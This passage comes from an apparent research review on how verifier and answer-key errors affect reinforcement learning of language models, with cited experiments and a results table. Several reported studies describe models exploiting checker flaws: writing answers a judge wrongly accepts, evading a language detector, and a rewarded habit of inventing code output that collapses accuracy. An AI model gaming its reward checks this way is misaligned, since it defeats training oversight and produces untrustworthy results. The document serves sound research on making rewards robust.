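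These errors reduce the training signal. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for half of the problems, so the model learned nothing from them. Re-checking reduced that share to 35%. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting the false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

Precision is just as hard to compare between runs. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to program, using a model judge with 4 billion parameters in one run and one with 30 billion in another. The best score was 0.704 with the smaller judge and 0.871 with the larger. The smaller judge had lower precision but slightly higher recall. This doesn't establish that false positives do more harm, because they measured each judge on the answers of the model it was training. A model that learns less has a lower pass rate, which lowers the judge's precision even if a and b stay the same. There was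 also only one run per judge, and Plesner and colleagues draw no conclusion about which error is worse.

### How real errors depart from constant rates

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited answer checkers without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so every rejection had to be an error. Four checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same program with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites.

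These percentages show that b depends on how a model formats its answers, but they aren't flip rates, because models don't write all these forms equally often. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, so b could be far higher for a model that ends its answers with a full stop than for one that doesn't.

The audit also found a checker that tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. In testing, it accepted all such wrong answers above that threshold and none below it. Its average false positive rate of 16% therefore reflects only the share of test answers that were that large.

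Errors of this kind do not average out over repeated attempts. If b is 14% on average, the checker could be rejecting one in seven right answers to every problem, which would slow learning a little everywhere. It could also be rejecting every right answer to one problem in seven and none to the others. In that case, the model would get no useful reward on the affected problems, however long it trained.

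In a second paper, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how strongly verifier errors cluster. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of about 25,000 maths problems. Errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. In a partial run with a larger model, the overall correlation was 0.66.

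Xin warns that differences in difficulty may explain part of this. A checker that errs only on right answers makes no errors on a problem the model never solves, which creates some correlation even when b is constant. But if a and b were the same for every problem, the correlation could not exceed the larger of the two, so a correlation of 0.53 would need a flip rate of at least 53%. That seems far too high, because the strictest checker accepted 24.7% of the answers and the most lenient 26.3%. The flip rates must therefore differ between problems if the programs identified the errors correctly, but people had checked only 5,556 of the 200,000 answers.

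The rates also change with the model that writes the answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with answers that are more difficult to compare. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a judge that had no answer key. The judge's *a* rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged got stronger. Its *b* was 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

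Testing a verifier before training can mislead, because training changes the model whose answers it checks. Huang and colleagues used a judge to give a second opinion on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Using a general-purpose model as the judge raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned a judge for the task, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. With this judge, average accuracy after training was only 55.6%, and the model learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

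Even if a starts low, it can grow during training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a problem are right, 10% contain one particular mistake that the verifier always accepts, and 70% contain mistakes that it rejects. Then a is 12.5%, b is zero and J is 0.875. Training rewards the accepted mistake as much as the right answer. If both grow in proportion, the model ends with 67% right answers and 33% wrong ones. By then a is 100%, and learning stops because every answer gets a reward. If a had stayed constant, the pass rate would have climbed towards 100%.

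### Injected systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this under controlled conditions by training two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program graded the answers correctly, and the experimenters then added one kind of error at a time to its verdicts. Some errors were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on a property of the answer. The table shows the share of 500 new problems answered correctly after training.

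| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, a = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, b = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

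Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not caught up at b = 50%. The models learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved as usual, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, so that b was close to 100% at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo found a way around the language detector. A model can't avoid rejection this way if the verifier rejects all answers to some kind of question.

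Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, *a* climbed to almost 100% within about 50 steps, so nearly every answer got a reward and progress stopped. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting approximate answers on only one side of the right value. This halved the range of accepted mistakes and so lowered the initial error rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

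The last two rows have the same kind of error but very different results. In one, the model added a harmless word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. In the other, the word came with a habit of writing code and inventing its output, and training made the whole habit more common.

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. The outcome depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases from worse answers led to collapse if they were frequent, but rare ones tended to disappear during training and did little harm. Phrases from better answers usually led to a plateau.

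How often the verifier rewarded the bad habit mattered too. When the word tied to the habit led to a false acceptance only half the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. The verifier always rewarded right answers, so they earned more reward on average than the habit did.

The pattern held with three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but it comes from one arithmetic task with errors chosen by hand. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word that had caused the collapse, so that error had no effect on it.

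### Weak tests in practice

Zhang studied naturally occurring false positives. Two sets of 400-step training runs used the same small programming model, 250 MBPP problems and five random seeds. One set used the original tests for rewards, and the other used the extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang then scored both on 292 other problems, using only extra tests.

The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed performance on the held-out problems, where the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had said in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful loss.

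The errors were concentrated in problems with weak tests, which Zhang identified before training by sampling 16 programs per problem. On those problems, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that about 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits.

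The J analysis from the previous section also predicts a small gap. Wrong programs that were rewarded made up about 4% of all programs written in training. If the original tests rejected no correct programs, a is roughly 9% and J is 0.91. With a pass rate slightly above one half, J/σ is then about 8% lower than with perfect tests. The models improved by only 2 to 3 points on the held-out problems, so learning 8% more slowly would reduce that gain by about 0.2 points. The match may be a coincidence, given the width of the interval, but a small loss is unsurprising when the models improved so little.

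The analysis is less accurate about the wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout, although with a positive J the wrong programs should gradually have disappeared. The share also did not grow over 800 steps in two other small models. The untrained models had already written the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have preserved these mistakes without adding others.

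Zhang's result is compatible with the collapses in the arithmetic experiments if we consider what a model could gain from the verifier's errors. In the arithmetic task, one habit earned a reward on every problem. A weak MBPP test accepts particular wrong programs for one problem, and a mistake that passes there doesn't help on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish errors that a model can learn to exploit from those it cannot. But often nobody knows which kind an error is until a model has exploited it during training. The phrase experiments suggest a possible way to predict this, though only for arithmetic. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so a larger model might still find a trick that works across many weak tests.

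### Wrong answer keys

A verifier that works perfectly will also give wrong verdicts on a question whose answer key is wrong. It rejects every right answer, so b is 100%, and accepts the one wrong answer that matches the key. J for that question is therefore −a, which is zero or negative.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys taken from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on maths problems fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The model could easily produce these wrong answers, and its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys.

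An earlier study had reported much smaller losses with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong ("100% noise"). Zhu and Kang re-checked those keys and found that at least 16.4% were right. The keys were answers that a checker had rejected, and some of the rejections were false negatives, as in Xu and colleagues' audit.

When half of the answer keys were wrong, none of five modified training methods came within 3 points of training on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang ran with the true error rates. That correction assumes the same error rates for every question. When J is negative for some questions and positive for others, no single adjustment can make the rewards favor correct answers on all of them.

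Naturally occurring mistakes were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang found that 62% of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original versions than on the corrected ones.

Lv and colleagues reported tolerance to noise and Zhu and Kang called it "destructive", but they measured similar losses. MATH-500 scores fell by about 4 points when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and by a little over 3 points when Zhu and Kang trained with half of the answer keys wrong. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious loss.

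Two of Zhu and Kang's results don't fit the theory. When every answer key was wrong, J was negative or zero for every question, so training should have made the model worse. The trained model still beat the untrained one on single attempts, by about as much as a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. When the keys were random numbers, J should have been almost zero because the model would rarely match a random key by chance. Training should therefore have changed the model little, but its accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the starting level.

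### How far the constant-rate model carries over

The J/σ formula depends only on how often the verifier errs, so for one problem at one moment it remains correct even when errors are systematic, provided that a and b are the error rates for that problem and for the answers the model currently writes.

Using one pair of error rates for all problems can mislead. If 10% of the keys are wrong and the verifier is otherwise perfect, the model learns at full speed on most problems and is pushed towards a wrong answer on the rest. The average J, about 0.9, instead predicts slightly slower learning on every problem. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their correction leaves some bias when errors depend on content, and they describe their a and b as "effective" rates.

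The other difficulty is that a and b can change a lot during training. With the verifier that rejected English, J began near zero, which predicts almost no learning, yet both models learned. With approximate answers, J began high and fell to almost zero as the mistakes the verifier accepted became more common.

Even an up-to-date J cannot explain the collapses. The verifier in those runs never rejected a right answer, so b was zero and J was 1 − a, which cannot be negative. By the formula, accuracy should at worst have stopped improving, but it fell almost to zero. The formula treats each problem separately, whereas training a language model on one problem also changes its answers to others. The rewarded habit earned a reward on every sum, whereas a right answer helps with only one, which is probably why the habit displaced correct arithmetic.

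Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier in one step out of ten, most plateaus became delays, but they had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse.
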